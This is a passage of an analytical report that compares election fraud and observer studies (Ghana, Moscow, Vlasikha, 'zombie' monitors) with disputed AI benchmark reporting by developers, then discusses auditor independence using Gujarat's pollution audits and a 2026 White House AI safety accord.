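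Registration grew by about 26% on average between 2004 and 2008. Within the 13 constituencies, it grew by 3.5 percentage points less in areas assigned an observer, but an observer in another area within 5 kilometres raised growth by 2.7 points. Growth was also lower across the observed constituencies as a whole, though the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.086). Word of the observers may have spread.

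| Electoral area | Growth in registration, compared with constituencies without observers |
|---|---|
| Observer assigned, none in other areas within 5 km | 7.6 points lower |
| Observer assigned, and one in another area within 5 km | 5.9 points lower |
| No observer, none within 5 km | 4.1 points lower |
| No observer, but one in another area within 5 km | 1.4 points lower |

When Ichino and Schündeln left the neighbouring areas out of the calculation, they could no longer detect any effect of observers. Overall, they estimate that observers prevented about 4,600 registrations in the 13 constituencies. The same effect across Ghana would have prevented 87,000, more than the opposition's winning margin of under 50,000 votes in that year's presidential run-off. This doesn't show that more observers would have changed the winner, because the constituencies weren't representative of the country,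 parties might have adapted to a national programme, and a false registration doesn't always lead to a false vote.

Displacement was smaller overall in the 2012 election. EGAP's *Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana* reports that relocation raised overvoting (more votes than registered voters) by only 13%, even in districts with many observers, so the observers still reduced fraud on balance. In competitive districts, they even deterred fraud at stations where they weren't present. But in the parties' strongholds, a lot of fraud moved to other stations, presumably because a dominant party has reliable people at most stations there and fewer rivals watching them.

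The Moscow experiment is much better evidence that fraud took place than that observers reduced it across the city. Suppose officials made up for all the votes United Russia lost at the 156 observed stations by adding votes at the other 3,008. If the stations were of similar size, this would raise the party's share at the others by only about half a point (10.8 × 156/3,008). The experiment would still find almost the same difference between observed and unobserved stations, even though the total amount of fraud in the city hadn't fallen.

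### Waiting until the observers go home

Since Russia introduced multi-day voting in 2020, ballots have often spent a night or two in the polling station without observers. Golos says this creates great opportunities for vote rigging. It mentions a torn indicator tape on a ballot bag in Dolgoprudny, outside Moscow, but tape can tear by accident.

Much stronger evidence comes from Vlasikha, a closed town near Moscow that houses the headquarters of Russia's nuclear missile force. Podlazov and Makarov examined its council election of 6–8 September 2024 in *A dual approach to proving electoral fraud using statistics and forensic evidence*. After each of the first two days, officials at the nine polling stations sealed that day's ballots in a numbered security bag and locked it in a safe. Observers and candidates were there almost continuously during the day, taking photos and videos. At night,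 the law allowed only police to stay, outside the sealed room.

When the investigators compared the pictures weeks later, they found that at seven of the nine stations, the tape on a bag looked different at the count than it had when officials sealed it. The width of the tape or the spacing of the digits had changed, for example, but the number still matched the log. Podlazov and Makarov conclude that the factory had made pairs of bags with the same number. Someone could then peel off the tape, replace the ballots and reseal the bag with tape from the other bag in the pair. At one station, the pictures show that someone had swapped the whole bag and forged the signatures on it. At least 11 of the 18 bags showed signs of tampering. They held 1,479 ballots, about 43% of the valid paper ballots in the count.

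The order of the ballots provided a separate test. Officials read them out one by one, and the observers' recordings preserved the sequence. Ballots from many different voters should come out in an irregular order, while a stack that one person filled in may produce a long run of identical votes. If a candidate's name is marked on a share *p* of *n* ballots, the chance of finding at least *s* of those ballots in a row is at most

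[1 + (1 − *p*)(*n* − *s*)] × *p*<sup>*s*</sup>.

At station 220, one United Russia candidate had votes on 176 of 346 ballots, including 77 in a row. Under the formula, the chance of a run that long is roughly 3 in 10²¹. At station 215, where the bags showed no sign of tampering, the longest run for a candidate with 48% support was eight.

The calculation assumes that the ballots are independent. In a garrison town, soldiers who voted together under orders might also leave runs of similar ballots, although Podlazov and Makarov argue that dropping ballots into the box and tipping them out again scatters them. The evidence from the tape doesn't depend on this assumption, and it agrees with the statistics at eight of the nine stations. At the other one, the physical evidence is insufficient.

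Much of the evidence came from the losing side. Fourteen Communist candidates helped collect it, and an earlier version of the paper, *Dual approach to proving electoral fraud via statistics and forensics* (2024), lists Makarov as a voting member of the town's election commission. Nobody reports seeing a swap. Russian courts refused to annul the election, and one found "no evidence of significant irregularities". But the courts refused to call witnesses or request the purchase records for the bags, and the overnight video from the polling stations no longer exists, so the rulings do little to counter the physical evidence.

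The Communists officially won none of the 15 council seats. Podlazov and Makarov think the opposition really won about half or more. They studied only one small town, so their work can't show how common the method is, but the same manufacturer has supplied bags to commissions across Russia.

### Changing a different stage

Officials can also wait and change the figures at a higher office, as Poland's did in the 1946 referendum. The Moscow slides list violations at this higher level for 18 of 118 stations. In three cases, officials made large corrections of 16–25% in United Russia's favour, and in three more they made small ones of 1–5%. The slides don't describe the other 12.

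Governments can also shift their cheating to the campaign. After Armenia's 2003 elections, the OSCE condemned widespread fraud in the voting and counting. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Obsolete Observers*, before the 2007 parliamentary vote the president and his allies relied on biased media coverage and pressed government employees to campaign for them. They won, and the monitors gave the election a passing grade.

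A study of 944 elections between 1990 and 2007, reported in the Wilson Quarterly, found that the rule of law tended to decline after high-quality monitoring. Monitoring may push governments towards manipulation that does more lasting damage, but a correlation across countries is weak evidence for that. *Improving electoral integrity with information and communications technology* notes that other cross-national research also finds no benefit from international monitoring, or even harm. It suggests that one reason may be that ordinary missions seldom send observers to a random set of stations. The field experiments solve that problem, but an experiment on polling-day fraud would have missed most of what Armenia's government did in 2007.

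### Inviting friendly monitors

A government that expects criticism can also invite observers who won't criticize it, whom political scientists call "zombie" monitors. *Zombies Ahead* (Sunn Bush, Cottiero and Prather, 2024) defines low-quality monitors as international groups that are neither willing nor able to report fraud. Such a group may send only a few people, who arrive for election day and visit few polling stations or none. Some groups have praised an election before the polls closed.

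Sunn Bush and colleagues collected data on 141 monitoring organisations at national elections. Low-quality monitors attended about 23% of the elections in 2000 and 39% in 2020, by which time they were about as common as high-quality ones. Both kinds observed Azerbaijan's parliamentary election of February 2020. The OSCE's observers concluded that restrictive laws and the political environment had prevented genuine competition. The Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, called the same election competitive, open and free. Observers from another regional organisation, GUAM, said the election met the OSCE's standards.

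Russia is the main backer of these groups. It began promoting them in the early 2000s, after uprisings in several post-Soviet countries over elections that OSCE observers had condemned. Sunn Bush and colleagues found that countries with closer ties to Russia, and members of regional organisations made up mostly of autocracies, were more likely to host low-quality monitors. They found only limited evidence that less democratic countries in general were more likely to do so. South Africa, a democracy, has hosted observers from the Southern African Development Community, which the study classes as low-quality partly because member states don't let it publish final reports. The presence of such a group is therefore not evidence of fraud in itself, but its approval is weak evidence that an election was fair, much as a clean audit is weak evidence when the company chose and paid the auditor.

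Voters may not make that distinction. Sunn Bush and colleagues cite an experiment in Tunisia in which observers from the Arab League, whose member states are largely authoritarian, raised an election's credibility more than better-qualified observers from the European Union and the United States did. Tunisians regarded the Arab League observers as relatively capable and unbiased.

Özkaraca and Pratt (2026), in *Blaming the Refs*, described a hypothetical disputed election in Kenya to about 1,000 Kenyan citizens and about 200 current and former US foreign policy officials. A critical report from international observers lowered both groups' opinion of the election. The government in the scenario then either attacked the observers' credibility or pointed to praise from a friendly monitor. Neither reply improved the Kenyans' opinion overall.

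The Americans were easier to persuade. Both replies partly restored their confidence in the election, but attacking the observers caused a backlash when the officials chose a policy, and citing the friendly monitor didn't. The officials were discussing an imaginary election and had no real aid to withhold, so it's unclear how far a friendly monitor would protect a real government. But foreign officials decide whether to suspend aid, and a government may only need to make them doubt the critical report.

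## Have AI benchmark scores been altered or selectively counted?

Since 2025, critics have accused some AI developers of leaving out test items, comparing scores from different harnesses, revising figures after publication or picking the best of many private results. Meta also advertised a score from a different version of its model. Each case resembles something election officials have done, but Meta's is the only one in which a senior insider has said that anyone manipulated the results.

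### Leaving out test items

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 with a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems. The score covered only 477 of them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) lists the other 23 by name in a footnote and explains that they couldn't run on the company's infrastructure.

GPT-5's score of 74.9% on 477 problems means it solved about 357. On all 500 problems, its score would be 71.4% (357 solved) if it failed the 23 omitted ones and 76% (380 solved) if it solved them all. That range is wide enough to affect the ranking, because two days earlier Anthropic had announced a score of 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 on all 500 problems.

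OpenAI soon got the missing problems to run and promised in *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (September 2025) to report on all 500 from then on. Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding* reports that GPT-5 scored 72.8% in the new release. That is 364 problems, seven more than before. If GPT-5 did equally well on the original 477, it solved only about 7 of the 23 restored problems, and leaving them out had raised its score by 2 points. But a second run could easily differ by that much, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* mentions a check in which such omissions had a negligible effect.

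The technical explanation is credible, and nobody has documented an intent to deceive. Epoch AI also had to leave out 16 problems, typically because the tests needed network access or the code didn't work with the specified versions of other software. Anthropic used 489 problems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI had already used 477 for its o3 and o4-mini models, so it presumably didn't choose which problems to omit by looking at what GPT-5 got wrong.

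Dropping a test problem that even a correct answer can't pass is closely parallel to voiding a ballot that shows no choice. Testers and election commissions are right to do this, but they should settle the rule before they know whom it helps, and then apply it to everyone. OpenAI seems to have met the first condition, but developers were using different sets of problems, so nobody met the second. The candidate lists that Poland's authorities voided in 1947 are a much poorer parallel, because OpenAI named the problems it had left out and any reader could redo the calculation.

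### When the test itself rejects valid answers

OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified by discarding faulty items from an older benchmark, SWE-bench. According to its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the company kept 500. The best time to remove bad items is at this stage, before anyone has a score to protect.

The review missed many faulty problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

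The most common fault was a test that required a detail the problem never mentioned. For example, one problem could be solved in many ways, but its test accepted only solutions containing a function called `get_annotation`. This is like voiding a ballot because the voter's cross extends outside the printed square. Such tests can favour a model that was trained on the original solution and reproduces the function's name, although nobody designed them to favour a particular developer.

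OpenAI also found evidence of this. The problems come from public code that developers also use to train their models, so a model can pick up answers without anyone intending to cheat. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

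Later results raise more doubts. Another testing organisation, Vals AI, put Claude Opus 5 at 97% on 1 September 2026, according to its archived results page, *SWE-bench Verified*. If that run covered the same 500 problems, the model failed only 15, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers had judged extremely difficult or impossible. Either the model had learned the answers during training, or the reviewers had overestimated the difficulty. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each problem, an omission Ganhotra (2026) complains about in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*.

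OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after finding similar faults in it. An automated check flagged 200 broken tasks, human reviewers identified 249, and OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken. So even people with no stake in the answer can disagree about which items are valid. Whoever decides therefore has some room to favour one side, as a counting official does under the rules on doubtful ballots.

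### Two harnesses in one comparison

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games made by the ARC Prize Foundation. A model must work out the rules by playing, and its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with human players.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. The standard harness treats every developer's model alike and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra's best score with it was 62.7%. The other harness used features of OpenAI's programming interface that kept the model's private reasoning between moves and summarized long histories. With this harness, Astra scored as high as 99.9%, and it scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", so the harness affected the score far more than the reasoning effort did.

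OpenAI had argued for its harness five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The standard harness deleted the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing these two settings raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

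This is a reasonable case, because OpenAI uses the same settings in its products and any customer can turn them on. ARC Prize also has a good reason for its standard harness, because it wants to compare models under identical conditions. Either score is honest if the reader knows which harness produced it.

The problem is that the results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, even though only Sol was tested with the standard harness, as the technology news site TNW points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI's footnote disclosed Astra's harness but did not mention that Sol's was different. TNW admits that it repeated the comparison in its own launch coverage.

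With the standard harness for both models, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, a gap of about 55 points instead of 92. Sol would presumably also do better with OpenAI's harness, scoring about 22% if its score rose by the same factor as on the public games. Astra is far ahead in all of these comparisons, so the improvement is real, but the table exaggerated it by mixing harnesses.

Turkey's 2017 referendum is a fairly close parallel, because an unstamped ballot could be valid in one place and void in another. In both cases someone added up or compared results produced under different rules. OpenAI also had reason to know how much the difference in rules mattered, because its own staff had measured it in July. That makes the omission harder to excuse, but it doesn't show that OpenAI intended to mislead, and the footnote about Astra's harness is some evidence that it didn't.

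Detection was much easier than in Turkey because ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores on launch day, with a full table of the runs. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses and labels each clearly.

### Changing the figures after publication

OpenAI also changed other figures in the Astra announcement. It first published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September, then took it down. A revised version was widely visible by about 5 p.m. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared copies that a web archive had saved in the meantime. The last column below comes from OpenAI's own table as it stood two days after the launch.

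| Score | 3 Sept., 2:23 p.m. | 3 Sept., about 5:20 p.m. | 4 Sept. | 5 Sept. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2.0% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, Sol (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% | 83% |
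| Recent ExploitBench, Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |

The hallucination rate measures how often a model makes false claims, which in this test were apparently about its own capabilities. The original figures made Astra look about three times as reliable as Sol, and the revised figures made it look almost five times as reliable. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Astra's score stayed the same while the other two models' scores fell.

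An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. The spokesperson said the company had "made fixes" so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the available models' performance. OpenAI changed its explanation for taking the post down. It first cited a bug in its publishing system, then an internet outage, and finally a reason it could not disclose but said was unrelated to the benchmark figures.

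Noise could explain some of the changes. The FrontierMath percentages fit a test of 41 problems, so Fable's fall from 87.8% to 78% would mean it solved 32 problems instead of 36. A different run or a grading change might cause that. The hallucination rate is harder to judge. TNW reports that the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy found that OpenAI hadn't published the number of test items. A fall from 4.2% to 2% would be a drop from 21 errors to 10 on a test of 500 items, but only from about two errors to one on a test of 50.

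Some revisions made Astra look worse by comparison. Astra scored 39% on the recent version of ExploitBench, an internal test of whether models can turn newly found software flaws into working attacks. Raising Sol's score from 5.5% to 11.5% narrowed Astra's reported lead. Two Anthropic scores on a medical benchmark also went up.

OpenAI's explanation of the Sol figure also changed. It told Forlini that the 11.5% came from a level of reasoning that customers couldn't buy. In a footnote to its later table, OpenAI called the 5.5% an artefact of a 300-turn limit that real customers wouldn't face, and gave 11.5% as the score with fewer limits. Both numbers may be accurate, but a developer can still choose the more flattering one. In this case, though, OpenAI's table went back to the number that made its older model look worse.

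Reuel and Hardy use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI thinks the changes were more ordinary. He says companies are often still settling the model version, harness and grading in the last hours before a launch, and he would like them to say what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

The quick return to the original numbers suggests there was no plan to inflate them, although launch-day readers may never have seen the corrections. No message or admission shows that anyone at OpenAI intended to deceive, so this isn't a documented case of fraud.

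The parallel with officials who rewrite the totals is also weak because the archived web pages are only copies of earlier announcements, whereas Venezuela's opposition could check the announced result against tally sheets. The pages prove that OpenAI changed its figures, but they don't show which figures match the underlying test results.

OpenAI handled a later correction better. On 22 September it changed Astra's scores on another set of medical tests in the model's system card, the technical and safety report that accompanies it. In the card's change log, OpenAI gave the date and explained that it had misconfigured the earlier tests.

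### Publishing the best of many attempts

Before the launch, OpenAI sent journalists a draft that gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result for the highest level of reasoning effort. The 99.9% in the final announcement was the best result across six effort levels, and OpenAI states in its table that it reports the maximum score at any effort. Picking the best of six results makes little difference here because all of them are above 96%, but it matters more when scores are noisy and outsiders don't know how many attempts there were.

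Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard that LMArena runs and now calls Arena, has faced a complaint of selective counting. A user types in a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings that account for the strength of each model's opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. It found that a few large companies had tested many versions of their models privately, with no obligation to publish the results. Meta tested as many as 27 in a single month before it released its Llama 4 models.

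Choosing the best result raises the expected score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company enters the same model 27 times, and each rating has a margin of error of ±20 points, or a standard error of about 10. The highest of the 27 ratings will, on average, be about two standard errors above the model's true rating, so the company gains about 20 points from luck alone. Real versions differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead would be genuine. If the leaderboard keeps collecting votes after the release, they should gradually remove the gain from luck.

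In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena denied giving large companies special treatment. It said any provider could submit as many public and private versions as it liked, as long as there was capacity, and that large companies submitted more because they developed more. In a statement reported by The Decoder, a technology news site, LMArena also defended private testing as a legitimate way to find out which version people prefer.

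Singh and colleagues entered the same model more than once and got different ratings, such as 1069 and 1054. LMArena also objected that the margins of error overlapped, so there was no evidence that the ranking would differ. The 15-point gap could be due to chance, but that doesn't answer the complaint about selection, because a company that can keep its highest rating and discard the rest benefits from chance differences.

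The large companies also received more data from the contests. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI received 19.2% and 20.4% of it, while 83 models whose weights were free to download shared 29.7%. In an experiment, they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Training towards the test in this way may produce a model that Arena's users really prefer, without making it better at anything else.

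According to the study, Arena had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models without telling their makers, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Retiring old models makes room for new ones, but it can also distort the ratings of the remaining models, because each model's rating depends on which other models it has beaten.

Several of the researchers had an interest in the outcome because they worked at Cohere, a developer that had entered its own models and suspected that Arena was showing them too rarely. They disclosed this and that Cohere had tested private versions as part of the study. Their evidence of private testing doesn't depend on their motives, and LMArena didn't deny that the testing took place.

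The parallel with fraud at the count is weak, because no election official can hold 27 elections and announce only the best result. The companies deliberately chose which results to publish, but Arena allowed it. Singh and colleagues don't document an intent to deceive the public. They recommend that Arena permanently publish every score, including those from private tests, and limit how many versions each provider can test at once, for example to three.

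### Entering a different model

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and advertised a high Arena rating for one of the models, Maverick. According to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the version Meta had entered was experimental and "optimized for conversationality". The version the public could download was different, and it later entered the ranking at around 32nd place, whereas the experimental one had been second.

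Meta had labelled the experimental version in the small print of its announcement. A spokesperson said the company experimented with many custom versions. The head of its generative AI group denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained the models on test questions, and said early software problems had caused the uneven quality that users noticed. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit voters' preferences.

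Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, made a much stronger criticism in January 2026, when he told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had been upset and had lost confidence in everyone involved.

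This comes closer to documented intent than any of the other cases. If Meta chose a different model for each benchmark and presented the scores as one model's results without making the substitutions clear to readers, it manipulated the evaluation. But LeCun also said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so he may have been repeating what colleagues told him. He was leaving to start a company based on a rival approach, after a change of management that he openly disliked. No published internal messages or test logs support his account, and Meta had disclosed the Arena substitution, though not prominently. His remark justifies a serious suspicion of fraud but doesn't prove it.

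The election parallel is only moderately close. At Vlasikha, somebody apparently replaced ballots between the vote and the count. At Arena, the votes were genuine and nobody has shown that the count was wrong, but they were cast for a model that the public didn't get, as if a party had put one candidate on the ballot and sent another to parliament.

Arena has since tightened its rules. The version of 30 April 2026 requires a provider to confirm in writing that a model tested before release is identical to the one it intends to release. The public must get access to the model within two weeks of the score's publication. If the released model differs, Arena takes the model off the leaderboard until it can test the public version. Another version of the policy, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also requires the provider to give Arena access for at least 30 days, which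 would allow time for a second test.

These rules directly address what Meta did. By themselves, they wouldn't stop a company from testing 27 versions and releasing the best one, since the released model would be the one that earned the score. They also rely at first on the provider's word, so Arena still has to check that the model on sale is the one its users voted for.

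## Who controls the test, the grading and the choice of auditor?

In 1947 Poland's Workers' Party controlled who filled in the tally sheets, so it had less need to alter them afterwards. A developer has similar power if it owns the benchmark, grades the answers or hires the auditor. It may never misuse that power, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it has.

### A benchmark that OpenAI paid for

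Epoch AI worked with outside mathematicians to compile the FrontierMath problems, most of which it keeps private. It announced the benchmark in November 2024, and OpenAI's o3 model set a record on it the following month. Many of the mathematicians hadn't known that an AI company was sponsoring their work.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* made the terms public in January 2025. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could read the problems and solutions, but Epoch AI was still preparing a holdout set of 50 problems whose solutions it would withhold from OpenAI. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

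Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding. It asked before the November launch and got permission in time for the o3 announcement. Even then, it didn't explain who owned the problems or who could read them. The contract had never stopped Epoch AI from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and it has admitted that it should have been more open with them.

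In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems and fully supported the holdout set. OpenAI employees had publicly called the benchmark "strongly held out". Outsiders can't check a verbal promise, and this one covers only training. A developer with the solutions could still try ten versions of a model on the problems and release the one that did best. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on the holdout set.

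The economist Paul Romer thought the holdout set was inadequate because OpenAI would own those 50 problems too and could read the questions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. He has a point, because a large developer could easily pay specialists to solve all 50. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. At an average of two days each, the whole set would take 100 days of specialists' time. Doing this would be deliberate cheating, though, and nobody has produced evidence of it.

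Even an honestly managed holdout set of this size can detect only a large advantage. Suppose a model can really solve half of the problems. Its score would have a standard error of about 7 points on the 50 withheld problems and about 3 points on the other 250. The two scores would have to differ by about 15 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. A developer could therefore gain 10 points from its access, and the difference might still look like chance.

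OpenAI later commissioned harder problems, which presumably became Tier 4 of the benchmark. In June 2026 Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The set now has 338 problems, 43 of them in Tier 4, and Epoch AI states on its results page that OpenAI funded the work and has exclusive access to a subset. Access is more useful when many problems contain errors, because a developer that can read the solutions can report mistakes that lower its own model's score, and its rivals can't. There is no evidence that OpenAI benefited in this way. But when OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, the model led Anthropic's Fable 5.1 by only about four problems on Tier 4, so even a small advantage could matter.

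Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a newer set of open research problems, launched in July 2026, which avoids the difficulty over solutions because none are known. Epoch AI runs the tests itself on the main models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and a solution counts towards the headline result only after a mathematician has confirmed it. A developer could still put extra effort into the listed problems, but it would have to solve them, which would be useful in itself.

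FrontierMath is only partly comparable to a packed election commission. Epoch AI does its own grading and can publish results that OpenAI dislikes, whereas Azerbaijan's police arrested commission members who wouldn't sign. The closer similarity is financial, since Epoch AI may want to keep OpenAI as a client. Economists have measured how that kind of dependence can affect inspectors' reports in a very different industry.

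### Pollution auditors who worked for the polluters

Since 1996 a court order in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system with the regulator's help.

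The old system's written rules were strict. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report. But the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants that reported a price had paid about 24,000 rupees (around $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

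To check the auditors' readings, the researchers sent staff from engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors hired by the plants reported 73% of their readings as between 75% and 100% of that limit and only 7% as above it. Of the repeat readings, 19% were in that range and 59% were above the limit.

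The repeat measurements did not bunch just below the limit. They would have if the auditors' readings had bunched there for an innocent reason, such as plants spending just enough on filters to comply or the government setting a limit that most plants could meet. Auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the repeat measurements found, probably because it was cheaper to write down a figure just inside the limit than to document how clean a plant was. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

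### Taking the choice away from the plants

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions during 2009 and 2010. By random draw, 233 of them came under the new system and 240 stayed with the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
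- Independent staff repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
- From the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

To set the bonus, the researchers calculated a score for each pollutant:

*d* = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of the repeat readings.

They averaged *d* over the water pollutants and over the air pollutants, then took the mean of the two averages. A negative result meant the auditor was reporting too little pollution. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee was still 45,000. Under this formula, an auditor who overstates one pollutant and understates another can still get a good score.

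The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors still put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, where 14% of the repeat measurements fell.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm only with itself and found that it reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants it hadn't chosen and that didn't pay it. The result therefore can't be explained by more honest firms signing up for the new system.

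Plants under the new system responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's (standard error 0.10), mainly because their wastewater was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference. Capping the top 1% of readings reduced it to 0.11.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the cuts in pollution came from the worst polluters. Accurate audits probably gave plants a reason to clean up only where the regulator was likely to act on the results. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%.

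The experiment can't show which part of the new system caused the effect, since every plant in the treatment group got the whole package. There is weaker evidence about the bonus alone. Reported pollution at these plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, but all the auditors became eligible at once, so something else may have changed at the same time.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can collect a higher fee and do no more work. If the plant still hires the auditor, a reputation for leniency may be worth more to the auditor than a good result in the checks. An auditor assigned at random may still skip the measurements if the fee doesn't cover them. The argument is convincing, so someone who copied only the random assignment couldn't count on an 80% reduction.

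Gujarat's regulator has since adopted parts of the system. It issued guidelines in 2015 that require random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. It also acted on the recommendation to set the fee in advance, according to 3ie (2019). J-PAL is the researchers' network and 3ie helped fund the study, so both have an interest in presenting it as a success.

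### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

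The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to the timetable set out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

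The order of these steps is a weakness. A company will choose its auditor a month before it must have standards for the auditor to apply, and it will write those standards itself. Gujarat's plants also chose their auditors, but they couldn't set the pollution limits.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was checking, or agree with the auditor to leave out the biggest risks. The gap is real, although Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain business if the government required accreditation.

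Desai mainly proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, published methods and independent quality reviews. These would help, but a company could still choose and pay its own auditor. Gujarat had qualifications, certificates and limits on how long a firm could serve one plant, but its auditors still reported false figures on a large scale. Independent quality reviews are the most promising remedy because they resemble the repeat measurements that Duflo and colleagues studied, although the study didn't test those measurements separately from other changes.

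The six companies' auditors will have more reason to be careful than Gujarat's did, because they will have a handful of famous clients, and journalists and rival firms will pay attention to their reports if the companies publish them. But Gujarat's reports went to a regulator that could shut down a plant, while under the accord the company's own board committee oversees the findings and the response.

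### State laws and federal proposals

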